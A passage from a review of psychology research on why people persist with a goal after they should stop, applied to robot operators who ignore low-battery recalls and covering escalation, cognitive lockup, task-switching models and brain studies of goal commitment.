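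Choosing a goal may also change which information people respond to. In another experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, participants moved towards a chosen goal while the values of that goal and its alternatives kept changing. As they progressed, they paid less and less attention to improvements in the alternatives, but they still responded when their own goal lost value. Designers therefore have reason to test messages about the target itself. An operator who ignores "Robot returning to base" might respond to "Target no longer needed", provided that it is true.

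Hubley (2024), in *Struggling to Let Go*, studied how past investment affects people's willingness to give up personal goals. Hubley calls anything that makes quitting less likely a "hook" and proposes that hooks may make people less willing to quit in general, or less responsive to signs that they should. An operator affected in the second way might understand a low-battery message but give it too little weight.

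Hubley's five studies, with 1,217 participants in total, give stronger evidence that investment in a goal is associated with reluctance to drop it than that investment causes the reluctance. In two surveys, students who had invested more in a goal were less inclined to drop it. The second survey asked about several kinds of investment. Effort and attention, which operators also invest in a target, were the most reliable predictors, while money seemed to matter least. But people tend to invest more in goals they care about, and caring could explain both the investment and the reluctance to quit.

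Hubley's third study comes closest to the operator's situation, because it measured persistence with a task that half the participants could not complete. Hubley recruited 525 people online to unscramble words. Everyone began with five minutes of solvable puzzles, then received either more solvable puzzles or impossible ones, and could stop at any time. Hubley told some participants that the second set continued the first task, so that they would feel they had already invested in it, and told the others that it was a new task.

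People who thought they were starting a new task spent less time on impossible puzzles than on solvable ones. Those who thought they were continuing a task showed no significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to impossible puzzles (p = 0.197), so chance could easily explain this apparent effect of commitment. The manipulation was also weak, because participants who thought they were continuing a task did not report feeling significantly more invested.

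A fourth study, with 301 people, varied how large an investment seemed. Participants marked how many hours they had put into a personal goal on a scale that ended at either 10 or 100, so seven hours looked like much more on the shorter scale. They also wrote about what might help or hinder the goal. Thinking about obstacles reduced commitment only among people whose investment looked small. The corresponding result for willingness to give up the goal was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

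The last study followed 107 students for a month. Those who had invested more at the start reported more commitment later, but were not significantly less willing to give up. Hubley's results make it plausible that investment makes people less responsive to bad news, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be in someone operating a robot with a joystick for a few minutes.

### Planning to stop and think

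If people ignore bad news because they would rather not think about it, planning in advance to think about it might help. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, tested if-then plans, which link a specific situation to a specific response. Such plans seem to make the situation easier to notice and make the response start more or less automatically.

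The first of their three experiments used a version of Staw's investment task with 83 people. Half of them visualised the plan "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" and wrote it out three times. People with the plan who received bad news reinvested less than the other three groups taken together. But the plan's effect was not significantly larger after bad news than after good news, and Doerflinger and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may have reduced reinvestment whatever the news. People without the plan invested about as much after bad news as after good news, so this experiment also did not reproduce the increase Staw had found.

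The other two experiments used simplified poker with real payments. Participants could see their own cards and the computer's, but had to pay to reveal five shared cards, at a price that doubled each time. They could quit at any time and keep their unspent points. A person who had paid for three cards and whose chances of winning had dropped sharply faced a choice similar to the operator's, between accepting a certain loss and paying more for a small chance of success.

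In the second experiment, 63 people planned either to deliberate or to decide quickly when the situation looked unfavourable. Those who planned to deliberate matched their decisions more closely to the odds and were quicker to give up bad hands. The third experiment, with 102 people, changed the trigger for the plans to the appearance of any new card and added a group with no plan. The deliberation group again followed the odds more closely than the group that planned to be spontaneous, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). People without a plan fell in between. Doerflinger and colleagues do not report a direct test of the deliberation plan against no plan in this experiment, so part of the difference may be due to the spontaneity plan encouraging hasty decisions.

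In the third experiment, people who planned to deliberate took 3.37 seconds per decision on average, compared with 3.15 seconds for people with no plan and 2.79 seconds for those who planned to be spontaneous. These small differences are encouraging, because even a busy operator could spare a fraction of a second. However, the participants were playing cards and did not have to keep a moving robot away from a metal target while thinking.

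A plan to deliberate may also be the wrong kind of plan for responding to a low battery. Doerflinger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in which people planned either to switch strategy after disappointing feedback or to think about how well their strategy was working. Those who planned to switch did so even if their performance had recently been improving, while those who planned to think switched only when the recent trend was also bad. Planning to think is better when the right response depends on circumstances, but the ISAE procedure already specified the response to a low battery, so a plan to let go would have been enough.

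The operators' low-battery drill had given them something close to such a plan, but it could not help the nine who missed the icon that was its trigger. The operators had not rehearsed the plan the way Doerflinger's participants did, and rehearsal might have made the icon easier to spot. A trigger that appears in the video would probably be safer, such as "If the robot drives away when I release the joystick, then I will look at the status panel," but nobody seems to have tried this with operators.

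### From investors to operators

People in the escalation experiments usually get the bad news in writing, with as much time as they need to read it. The results therefore concern how likely people are to persist once they have noticed a problem, P(persist | notice). They don't cover how the nine operators in the low-battery experiment came to persist.

In the countermeasure test, one of the 15 operators who knew about the battery carried on, compared with 41 of the 48 students in Arkes and Blumer's airline experiment who imagined having spent $10 million on an obsolete plane. The samples and tasks are too different for a formal comparison, but a gap is to be expected because the operators had a rule requiring them to stop, had spent only a few minutes on the mission, and would endanger an expensive robot by continuing. The students had no rule and were risking imaginary money. Escalation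 is probably more of a danger when an operator has spent hours on a search and has to decide without a procedure whether to give up.

An operator with a hand on the joystick also has to act to stop, by letting go, whereas an airline president can stop spending money by doing nothing. Entrapment experiments are closer to the operator's situation because people in them suffer small, continuous losses while they wait for a goal. The standard example, which Arkes and Blumer take from Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979), is someone who has waited so long for a bus that they are reluctant to take a taxi. This person may never make a distinct decision to continue, and neither may an operator who makes one correction after another. But each minute of waiting may also bring the bus closer, so continuing to wait is not necessarily a mistake.

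None of the predictions in the table below appears to have been tested on people operating semi-autonomous robots.

| Explanation | What an experimenter would vary | When operators should persist more |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Who chose the target | When they chose it themselves, especially after bad news |
| Sunk cost | Length of the journey to the target, with the same work left to do | After a long journey |
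| Avoiding waste | Whether the software saves a partial reading | When it discards the reading |
| Loss framing | Whether the recall message mentions losing the target or saving the robot | When it mentions losing the target |
| Commitment by choice | Whether operators accept the target before or after learning how little battery power there will be | When they accept it before |
| Commitment in public | Whether a colleague is watching | When someone is watching |

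The last prediction draws on studies cited by Hubley in which people became more entrapped when others could see them. Doerflinger and colleagues also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues to suggest that an audience may increase escalation. But an audience could easily reduce escalation in an operator, since a colleague who knows the procedure would expect the robot to go home.

An experimenter testing any of these predictions would have to make sure that every operator knew about the low battery, for instance by stopping the robot until the operator pressed a button and repeated the warning aloud. Otherwise, a long journey or an important target might seem to make operators stubborn when it had only made them less likely to notice the warning.

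## Experiments on leaving an unfinished task for a more urgent one

A robot operator, unlike people in most escalation experiments, may have to drop one job quickly to deal with another. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this situation in simulated control rooms, where they give participants a problem and then add a more urgent one before the first is solved. They call the tendency to finish the first problem anyway "cognitive lockup".

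A person who locks up first pursues two useful goals in the wrong order, whereas the nine operators in the low-battery experiment pursued a goal that the recall had cancelled. The experiments are still relevant to operators because both situations require someone to stop a task partway through.

### From plant faults to ship fires

Moray and Rotenberg (1989) defined cognitive lockup. In their experiment, as described in *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010), participants supervised a simulated thermal-hydraulic system with four subsystems. In one scenario, a single fault occurred. In another, a second fault appeared in a different subsystem before anyone could have fixed the first, and participants turned to it much later than they had turned to the first. Moray and Rotenberg attributed the delay to limits on how much information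 people can process.

Kerstholt and colleagues (1996) also had participants supervise four subsystems, but let them stabilise a subsystem that developed a further fault. Most participants didn't use this option and handled the faults one after another. They may have been unable to cope with two faults at once, or may not have understood what the option was for.

Meij (2004), in *Sticking to plans*, used a simulation of fires on a ship to try to explain lockup. Participants had to click on each fire to show they had detected it, then diagnose it and choose a treatment. According to Mioch and colleagues, people detected a second fire but left it until they had put out the first, so poor monitoring did not explain the delay. Making the diagnosis more complex did not increase lockup, which counts against Moray and Rotenberg's explanation.

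Meij concluded that lockup comes from a biased decision. People switched more readily when the benefits of switching obviously outweighed the drawbacks, but the drawbacks had to be disproportionately small, and some people locked up even then. Meij's result therefore concerns P(persist | notice), the probability that people persist with the current fire after noticing another. But people can notice a fire without comparing it with the current one, so some participants may have carried on without making a decision.

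Meij also found that people who had invested a lot in the first fire were more likely to stay with it if they had nearly finished, but less likely to stay if much of the work remained. A simple sunk-cost effect would have made them more likely to stay in both cases. Meij suggested that people who had already used much of their time felt more time pressure, which encouraged them to finish a short job and abandon a long one.

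### What it cost to finish the first fire

Schreuder and Mioch tested this suggestion in *The effect of time pressure and task completion* (2011) by varying time pressure directly. Their 46 participants were mostly students and people from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. To put out a fire, a participant asked up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone was injured, and used the answers to choose one of seven actions. After each question, the system froze for four seconds if the fire was normal and one second if it was urgent.

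Participants gained one point for putting out a normal fire and lost one if it burned down. For an urgent fire, they gained or lost three points. An urgent fire always burned down if the participant finished putting out the first fire before turning to it, so staying with the first fire scored 1 − 3 = −2. The participant with the highest score would win €20.

| Time pressure | Questions already asked when the urgent fire appeared | Time allowed for the first fire | Time allowed for the urgent fire | Score for switching | Score for staying |
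|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One | 55 seconds | 17 seconds | 4 | −2 |
| Low | Three | 55 seconds | 13 seconds | 4 | −2 |
| High | One | 20 seconds | 17 seconds | 2 | −2 |
| High | Three | 25 seconds | 13 seconds | 2 | −2 |

Under low pressure, a participant could put out the urgent fire and then return to the first one, scoring 3 + 1 = 4 points. Schreuder and Mioch state that doing both was impossible in the last scenario, where switching scored 3 − 1 = 2. It was probably impossible in the third as well, because people in a pilot test needed 18.6 seconds on average for a fire of that kind, and the 20 seconds allowed left only 1.4 seconds for anything else.

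Participants finished the old fire first in 11% of scenarios when the urgent fire appeared after one question, which Schreuder and Mioch count as 25% completion, and in 43% when it appeared after three questions, or 75% completion. Time pressure had no significant effect, alone or in combination with completion, so the results did not support Meij's suggestion.

Staying with the unfinished task lowered a participant's score by six points under low pressure and four under high pressure. Each participant met every scenario in the table twice, for a total of eight, so someone who always switched and made no mistakes would score 24 points. At the average lockup rate of 27%, a participant would stay about twice and lose roughly 11 of those points.

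However, the screen showed a timer for the first fire but not for the urgent one, so participants could not know that staying would always lose it. Suppose that a participant thought there was a probability q of finishing the first fire and still saving the urgent one. The expected score for staying would be:

1 + 3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 2

Under high pressure, this exceeds the two points for switching if q is above two-thirds, so an optimistic participant could have had a good reason to stay. Under low pressure, switching scored four points, which staying could match only if q were 1. Even an optimistic participant could not gain points by finishing first, but people locked up about as often as under high pressure.

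This comparison also complicates the finding about time pressure. High pressure gave participants a better reason to stay with the first fire, which should have increased lockup. Schreuder and Mioch take the lack of an increase as further evidence that pressure does not matter, but if pressure also made people quicker to abandon the first fire, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The closer a fire is to completion, the more a participant gains for each second of further work, which may explain part of completion's effect. Saving a normal fire rather than losing it is worth two points, and saving an urgent one is worth six. A four-question normal fire took 22.1 seconds on average, so the last quarter would take about 5.5 seconds if the work was evenly spread. A four-question urgent fire would take about 10 seconds because its freezes are shorter.

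- Normal fire with three-quarters of the work left: 2/16.6 ≈ 0.12 points per second
- Normal fire with one-quarter left: 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36 points per second
- Urgent fire: 6/10.1 ≈ 0.59 points per second

The urgent fire always deserved priority, but the choice was closer when the first fire was nearly out. Someone making rough but sensible estimates would therefore make more mistakes then, even without an attachment to finishing. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a desire to complete things, nor from the influence of past effort, since people who had asked three questions had also spent longer on the first fire.

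Participants may also have worried about losing their place. If the answers did not stay on the screen, someone who left after three questions had to remember the answers or ask again. An experimenter could test this by keeping the answers visible in half the scenarios. If that reduced lockup, designers could help operators leave a task by saving their progress.

Schreuder and Mioch also found that people took an average of 4.1 seconds to turn to the urgent fire at low completion and 5.9 seconds at high completion, compared with 1.1 seconds to respond to the first fire. Some of the delay may have occurred because participants could not act while the system was frozen after a question.

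Lockup fell from 34% on people's first attempt at a scenario to 21% on their second. They had probably learned from watching urgent fires burn down, because they did not see their scores until the end. But on the second attempt, people still locked up more often at high completion than at low completion. Losing the urgent fire once was evidently not enough for everyone, which is a reason to rehearse a robot recall more than once, and to do it when the operator has nearly finished reading the target.

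### The dispute over workload

Schreuder and Mioch found no sign that time pressure causes lockup, so they recommend decision support for pilots over tools that reduce workload. They also cite a 2006 study by Grootjen, Neerincx and Veltman, in which people dealt with emergencies on a ship. The study found no evidence of lockup. Overloaded participants did not know what to do and switched between tasks much more often than the best strategy required.

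Other researchers expect heavy workload to have the opposite effect. Dehais and colleagues list extreme workload among the conditions that may cause perseveration. In their model of pilots, Mioch and colleagues likewise assume that time pressure and having more tasks waiting make people less willing to switch. Each goal in the model has a priority that rises while the goal waits. The simulated pilot moves to a new goal only if that goal's priority exceeds the current goal's by more than a switching cost.

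Suppose that the current goal has a priority of 5 and a new one has a priority of 7. With a switching cost of 1, the new goal has to exceed 6, so the pilot switches. If time pressure raises the switching cost to 3, the new goal has to exceed 8, so the pilot stays with the current goal until the new one's priority rises above that level. Lockup is therefore temporary in this model.

The model raises the switching cost when a task needs more than 75% of the time available for it. Tasks needed at least 88% of the available time in Schreuder and Mioch's high-pressure scenarios and at most 40% in their low-pressure ones. Their result is therefore direct evidence against this part of the model, at least for ship fires.

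Two flight-simulator experiments from 2011 support the model. *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* measured how quickly 16 pilots started a new, high-priority task, and concluded that time pressure and having more tasks made lockup more likely. In *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person*, Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues had pilots fly an approach during which an autopilot failed and then the runway changed. When these events came later, leaving less time to prepare, pilots strayed further from their route. Jipp and colleagues interpreted this as lockup and found that the effect depended partly on the pilot.

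Straying from a route is weaker evidence of perseveration than leaving a fire to burn, because a pilot with less time may switch tasks promptly and still fly less accurately. The time taken to start a new task is a more direct measure, but busy pilots may start late because they are slower at everything rather than reluctant to leave their current task.

"Workload" also covers several conditions that could affect switching differently. A person facing many emergencies, like the overloaded people on the ship, might switch too much because many alarms interrupt each task. A person doing one demanding task, like an operator holding a camera on a metal target, might switch too little because they have little attention left for alarms. Both could still report the same effort.

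Mendl, Bratzke and Dreisbach propose in *Task switching promotes switch readiness* that a switch can make people generally readier to switch again, besides preparing them for a particular task. If that applies to larger tasks, a series of emergencies might lead an operator to switch repeatedly, while a long period of uninterrupted steering would not prepare the operator to leave that task.

Pauses could matter too. Participants in the ship-fire experiment had to wait four seconds after every question, which gave them a chance to look around and think about the other fire. Someone steering a robot by joystick gets no such pause and may damage it by looking away.

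Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, in *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*, give some evidence that people differ in how well they use pauses in a task. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving marker centred and could leave it to deal with other tasks. The researchers also measured executive control by how well each person ignored distracting arrows. Among the 27 people with usable data in the harder version of the joystick task, those with better executive control left more often when the marker was steady than when it was drifting away, while those with poorer executive control showed no such difference. Executive control did not significantly predict how often people switched overall.

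This analysis covers a small group and only the first three of six trials, so it needs repeating. It does suggest that the countermeasure worked with the ground robot partly because stopping the robot gave operators a safe moment to leave the steering task.

How a new task is signalled may also explain some of the disagreement. An urgent fire appeared as a distinctive blue symbol on a display that participants were already searching for fires, whereas the low-battery icon was outside the video. High workload might make people miss the icon but have little effect on whether they leave a fire they have seen.

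Researchers could test these explanations by combining the two tasks. Participants would fight the first fire either by asking questions or by steering a hose continuously, with one or several other fires burning. They would have to click on each new fire when they noticed it. If continuous steering delayed the click, workload would be causing unawareness. If participants clicked promptly but kept steering, workload would be causing lockup.

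Researchers should also keep pressure from high stakes separate from workload. In *Pressure in the spotlight*, Pennanen and Oksama (2026) had 30 students divide their time among four subtasks of different importance. They expected that pressure to achieve a result would worsen performance and draw the students' gaze to less important subtasks, but found no evidence of either. In an exploratory analysis, students did worse when they felt watched, but where they looked did not change. Being watched may therefore make operators perform worse without making them neglect other tasks.

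### A model of switching under overload

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, treat switching as a repeated choice. Their Strategic Task Overload Management model, or STOM, covers a person who has too much to do and can do only one task at a time. Every fraction of a second, the simulated person either stays with the current task or moves to one that is waiting. The odds depend on four attributes:

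- Priority: how important the task is, according to instructions or the demands of the job.
- Interest: how engaging the person finds it.
- Difficulty: how much mental effort it takes.
- Salience: how strongly a sound, light or other reminder draws attention to a waiting task.

Salience applies only to waiting tasks, because people don't need a reminder of what they are already doing. Engagement and priority can draw a person to a waiting task or keep them on the current one. For waiting tasks, Wickens and colleagues found that people chose the easier of two options about 63% of the time.

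Before factoring in these attributes, the model weights staying over switching by about 60 to 40. This ratio comes from 25 estimates of how often people switched in laboratory experiments, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for staying. In many of those experiments, researchers told participants to choose between two short tasks at random and do each equally often. Random choices would have meant staying about half the time, so even people trying to switch at random tend to repeat the same task.

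Lieberman, Amir and Carmon (2023), in *The entrenchment effect*, offer a possible reason. They gave people a tedious task and later let them switch to one they preferred, for the same pay and time. A substantial minority stayed with the tedious task, and more stayed after more repetitions of it. Lieberman and colleagues argue that the current task becomes easier to keep in mind, which makes preparing for another one feel hard. Interrupting the tedious task made people more willing to switch. The participants had no unfinished goal, so people can persist with a task even without a commitment to finishing it.

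In the low-battery experiment, nine of 13 operators were still at the target after 50 seconds. A 60 to 40 preference for staying is far too weak to explain this. Wickens and colleagues suggest about 0.7 seconds as the shortest time between choices. At that rate, a person who stays with probability 0.6 each time will switch after 2.5 choices on average, or less than two seconds. Fifty seconds allows about 71 choices, so for nine of 13 operators to remain, each would need to stay with a probability of about 0.995 every time.

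STOM would therefore have to explain the very long stays mainly through the task attributes. Steering was difficult and probably engaging, while the battery warning had little salience. Giving these attributes enough weight could produce such stays, but the model would not distinguish an operator who failed to notice the warning from one who noticed it and decided to continue, because it represents both cases as a waiting task that is not attractive enough. To represent the nine operators properly, it would need a separate step in which the person learns that the other task exists.

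The original model also leaves out the effect of the amount of work left, which Schreuder and Mioch found. Wickens and colleagues raise the possibility that people stay with a task because they have almost finished it, but conclude that "data are lacking here". The ship-fire results suggest adding this effect to the model, though its size would have to be measured in tasks similar to the one being modelled.

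### The test with a robotic arm

In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested STOM on two simulated astronaut tasks. Participants moved a robotic arm carrying an imaginary astronaut along a set path. Half steered it by hand, and half supervised an autopilot but still had to control speed, watch for hazards and change camera views. Everyone also looked after a spacecraft's air supply and repaired faults in it with a computer aid. On the seventh and last run, the aid unexpectedly gave no advice. The paper reports 56 participants in one place and 54 in another.

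Participants were told to stop the arm whenever the air supply needed more than a glance, so they had to alternate between the tasks. A head tracker recorded which screens they faced. They spent more time on the air supply when it had a fault, and less when they had to steer the arm by hand. During a fault, participants using the autopilot spent 73% of their time on the air supply with the computer aid and 83% without it.

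Wickens and colleagues conclude that people prefer to start easy tasks but find hard tasks "stickier" once they are doing them. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg (2014), in *Workload overload modeling*, had also found that people switched less when a task was harder. If this holds for operators, they may be most reluctant to leave a target when it is hardest to read.

The robotic-arm experiment does not show that people are reluctant to leave a hard task, however. A hard task may need more attention, and a person repairing a fault without help should spend longer on it. To show that difficulty makes people stay too long, researchers would need to introduce an urgent task and measure whether people leave a hard task later than they should.

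The model's fit also looks stronger than it is. The sum of interest, salience and difficulty accounted for 96% of the variation in attention across eight conditions. But the original model subtracted difficulty, and the researchers only added it after seeing that people spent more time on the harder tasks. They also left out priority, estimated one of the difficulty ratings from another analysis, and relied on 11 participants for some of the other ratings. With only eight averages to fit, this flexibility makes a close match much easier to get. A new experiment with the revised formula fixed in advance would be a better test.

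Leaving out priority may be a mistake for operators in particular. The researchers had told everyone that the arm and the air supply were equally important, so priority had little chance to matter in the experiment. They suggest that people overlook priority because they learn it beforehand and get no reminder during the task. An operator's display could include a reminder that a recall outranks the reading.

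### Switching between several robots or vehicles

An operator who supervises several robots has to switch tasks even when nothing goes wrong. In one experiment, participants supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. They were slower when they changed to a different kind of action than when they repeated the same one. This delay was longer when the robots had more automation, but did not depend on the number of robots. Adding automation can therefore make switching tasks harder even though it leaves the operator with less to do, possibly because operators know less about what a more independent robot has been doing.

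Researchers have tried to prevent bad choices by telling operators which robot to help next. They compared a display that showed every robot in trouble with displays that showed one at a time, chosen either by order of arrival or by quickest repair. Operators did worse than predicted when the system chose for them. *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance* reanalyses such data and suggests two reasons. People may switch less effectively when they have not chosen to do so, and they may find it easier to move to a robot close to the one they have just helped.

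Neither explanation is certain, but both matter for a recall. A robot that takes back control forces the operator to switch tasks at a time the operator did not choose. A short warning might let the operator finish a movement and then let go voluntarily, if the battery had enough charge for the delay. It might also lead the operator to try to finish the whole reading, so an experimenter would need to compare recalls with a warning to immediate ones.

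People who supervise vehicles can also be too quick to intervene. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 participants to watch videos from simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles, notice when a vehicle was stuck and assign it to another remote operator. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, and a text message explained why it had stopped. After ten seconds, the border of the video normally turned amber.

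Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert for the last stop in each 15-minute trial, expecting participants to miss more vehicles that needed help. Instead, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it. The researchers argue that people feel pressure to act when something is unresolved, and that the alert reassured them that the vehicle had registered the delay.

The display suggests a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that a green border meant the vehicle was moving, so if the border stayed green while the video showed it standing still, they had good reason to suspect a fault. The stops without an alert also always came at the end, when participants may have been more impatient.

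Participants were more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (r = 0.83). Over half of their unnecessary interventions were at stops to pick up or drop off passengers, which lasted 45 seconds on average. One participant described becoming more convinced of a malfunction as time passed without news. Several wanted to know what the passengers were doing, for instance through a camera inside the vehicle or more messages.

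These participants had no unfinished task of their own, so their behaviour cannot show whether people persist with one. But like the low-battery operators, they mistook a vehicle's deliberate behaviour for a fault. Messages strongly affected their decisions. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. A robot returning home could display its reason and remaining charge on the video throughout the journey, so that an operator who missed the first message would still see why it was leaving.

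## Attention, stress and the brain: measurements of people who persist

The nine operators who persisted in the low-battery experiment took in none of the three warnings on the screen. Goal commitment could still explain this if it affects what people notice as well as what they decide. Psychologists have two main accounts of how that might happen.

The older account concerns stress. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses. People first stop using the cues that matter least to the task, so a little arousal can improve performance by removing distractions, but more arousal makes them miss cues they need. On this account, a committed operator misses the battery icon because the stress of watching the robot keep driving away from the target reduces the range of cues the operator uses.

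In the newer account, choosing a goal is enough to make people give priority to information about it and less weight to information about alternatives, even when they are calm.

The low-battery mission cannot separate these accounts, because its operators were both under pressure and in the middle of a chosen task. Testing a calm operator who has nearly finished reading a target would be more informative, because that operator should notice the icon if stress causes the misses but may not if the goal does. The predictions are reversed for a frightened operator who has not yet chosen a target.

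### A fishing game that measures commitment

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) tested the newer account with a game in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. Thirty healthy adults filled nets with crab, octopus or fish. On each turn, three bars showed how much of each was on offer, and the player chose one to add to the net. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so players who switched kinds lost everything in it. Each full net earned £0.25, and the game lasted a fixed number of turns, so players earned more by filling nets quickly.

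Suppose a net holds 60 animals and already contains 30 crabs. At five crabs a turn, filling it takes six more turns. If the octopus offer jumps to 15 a turn and stays there, a player who empties the net can fill it with octopus in four turns. Offers drifted from turn to turn, and each had a 10% chance of a sharp rise and a 10% chance of a sharp fall, so switching was often the better choice.

The researchers compared players' choices with a model that simulated possible future offers and picked the kind of seafood that would fill the net soonest on average. This model matched the players' choices better than three simpler rules did, but the players stayed with their current goal longer than the model did. The fuller the net, the more reluctant they were to empty it.

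Everyone played 300 turns in a brain scanner and then 100 outside it. Before each turn outside the scanner, pictures of the three animals appeared for half a second in random places, and the player clicked where each had been. Players knew that their accuracy would not affect the offers, but they still located the animal they were collecting faster and more accurately than the other two.

The table gives the main effects as Cohen's d, calculated here as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. At a d of 0.42, about two in three people would show the effect.

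| Finding in 30 healthy players | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| More accurate at locating the current goal's picture than the others | 0.42 |
| Faster at locating the current goal's picture | 0.61 |
| Accuracy improves more with time for the current goal than for the others | 0.44 |
| Offers for the alternatives influence choices less as the net fills | 1.48 |
| Offers for the current goal influence choices less as the net fills | 1.32 |
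| The influence of the alternatives falls further than that of the current goal | 0.63 |

Players with a larger accuracy advantage for their own goal were also more reluctant to switch goals. The correlation was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73, so the link could be weak or strong. The correlation doesn't show that attention caused the reluctance, since someone who cares more about filling the net with crab might look at crabs more and refuse to give them up.

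As players spent longer on a goal, they got better at locating its picture but no worse at locating the others (d = 0.006), so "filtering" may be the wrong word for what happened to their attention. In their 2025 review, Holton and colleagues describe more committed people as worse at reporting information about alternative goals. But that description is based on the difference between how well people locate their own goal's picture and how well they locate the others, which can widen just because they get better at locating their own. Commitment may therefore help an operator see the target without making the battery icon harder to see. The players had to report all three pictures, though, whereas an operator might still miss the icon by never looking at it.

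### What this implies for the wording of an alarm

A player could switch because the current offer had collapsed, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because another had become much better, which they call temptation. As the table shows, both lost influence as a net filled, but frustration lost less. Even a warning about the operator's own goal might therefore work less well near the end of a reading than at the start.

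An operator who sees the low-battery icon has to work out that a low battery means a recall and that a recall ends the target reading. The message "Target reading cancelled: low battery" puts that conclusion first. It would also be true under the ISAE procedure, whereas "Target no longer needed" might not be.

The countermeasure test suggests that a message's position may matter more than its wording. The message was about the battery and the robot's return, not the target, yet all 11 operators understood it when it replaced the video. An experiment could compare the two influences by showing messages about the target and messages about the robot, each either over the video or at the edge of the screen.

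The fishing game also does not show whether players failed to notice better alternatives or noticed them but gave them too little weight. All three offers were on the screen at every choice, but the researchers did not track the players' eyes. Brain scans hint that the players' brains retained some information about the alternatives. As a net filled, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, stopped tracking the value of the best alternative. But the corresponding signal in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in changing strategy, did not decline significantly.

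Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, propose an explanation for persistence that doesn't depend on people overlooking anything. In their experiments, people had to keep selecting a goal until they reached a set target and earned a reward. People considered which goal was likely to succeed but gave too much weight to the progress they had already made. A model in which progress builds up value, called momentum, explained their choices better than the other models the researchers tried. Holton and colleagues, in a 2025 review, describe momentum as progress multiplied by the rate of progress. A half-read target that is quickly becoming legible would therefore have more momentum than one that has been half-read for a minute.

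If momentum keeps operators at a target, a clearer battery warning may not be enough, because they could understand it and still prefer to finish. To test for momentum, researchers could hide the offers in the fishing game after each choice and ask players to recall them. If players recalled the alternatives less well as the net filled, they were probably failing to take them in. Momentum would be the better explanation if players recalled the alternatives accurately but stayed anyway.

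### Patients who gave up more easily

Holton and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Between choices, the fullness of the net was most closely related to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Players in whom this relationship was stronger were more reluctant to switch (correlation 0.46) and had a larger accuracy advantage for their own goal (0.48).

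Brain activity that accompanies persistence need not cause it, so the researchers also tested people with brain damage. They recruited 26 patients and analysed the 23 who understood and completed the game. They searched the whole brain for areas where damage was associated with less persistence and found one, in the vmPFC, where five patients had damage. Four of the five also had damage at the spot identified in the scans of healthy players.

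Those four switched more readily than the other patients (p = 0.012) and than healthy people of similar age (p = 0.023). Persistence was measured as the number of turns a switch had to save, according to the model, before a person was as likely to switch as to stay. This number was 3.79 higher on average for the other patients. The five patients with vmPFC damage also filled a net in 0.76 fewer turns than the other patients, so they were not just switching at random. They did not do significantly better than healthy people.

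This is stronger evidence about causes than the scans provide, but it comes from four or five people. The search identified a damaged area of 269 voxels (small cubes of brain tissue), barely above the 255 needed for statistical significance. The comparison also concerns persistence, so it doesn't show that the damage worked by weakening attention to the goal. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, says the experiment demonstrated that the vmPFC supports goal commitment, a firm conclusion to draw from so few patients.

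### The proposal that stress weakens control

In *Momentary lapse of control* (2019), Dehais and colleagues emphasise another region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes. It helps people keep information in mind and update it, hold back a dominant response, and compare alternative plans. When it works poorly, an operator may keep steering because that is the response already under way.

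The proposed mechanism involves dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that regulate neurons. Neurons in the DLPFC fire less when levels of these chemicals are too low, as in a bored person, or too high, as in a highly stressed one. High levels also increase activity in deeper brain areas that promote fast, automatic responses. These responses may help someone escape immediate danger, but they are less useful when a robot does something unfamiliar.

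Dehais and colleagues cite studies that link psychological stress, very demanding tasks and very undemanding ones to lower DLPFC activity. They also cite a flight-simulator experiment in which pilots who made more errors on a card-sorting test of mental flexibility were more likely to continue landing in bad weather. These results fit the proposal, but the card-sorting result is a correlation, and some pilots may be inflexible even when they aren't stressed.

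This account is easy to fit to almost any operator after the event, because it allows stress, overload and boredom all to weaken the DLPFC. A better test would be to record operators' DLPFC activity before the battery runs low and use it to predict who will persist. This may be practical, since near-infrared sensors on the scalp can measure activity near the brain's surface without a scanner.

The comparison with patients is also complicated, because damage to different frontal regions is associated with different behaviour. Damage to the DLPFC is associated with more perseveration, but the patients with vmPFC damage persisted less than other people in the fishing game. People can also persist because they lack motivation. In another experiment that Holton and colleagues describe in their review, more apathetic people tended to continue a sequence of actions for too long. Their behaviour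 could look the same as that of an operator who desperately wants to finish.

Operators also differ from some patients in how they respond to information. A patient may keep sorting cards by an old rule despite feedback, whereas the countermeasure's message led most of the operators who received it to give up the target. However, the message reached them before they had begun to resist the robot.

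### Landing decisions in a brain scanner

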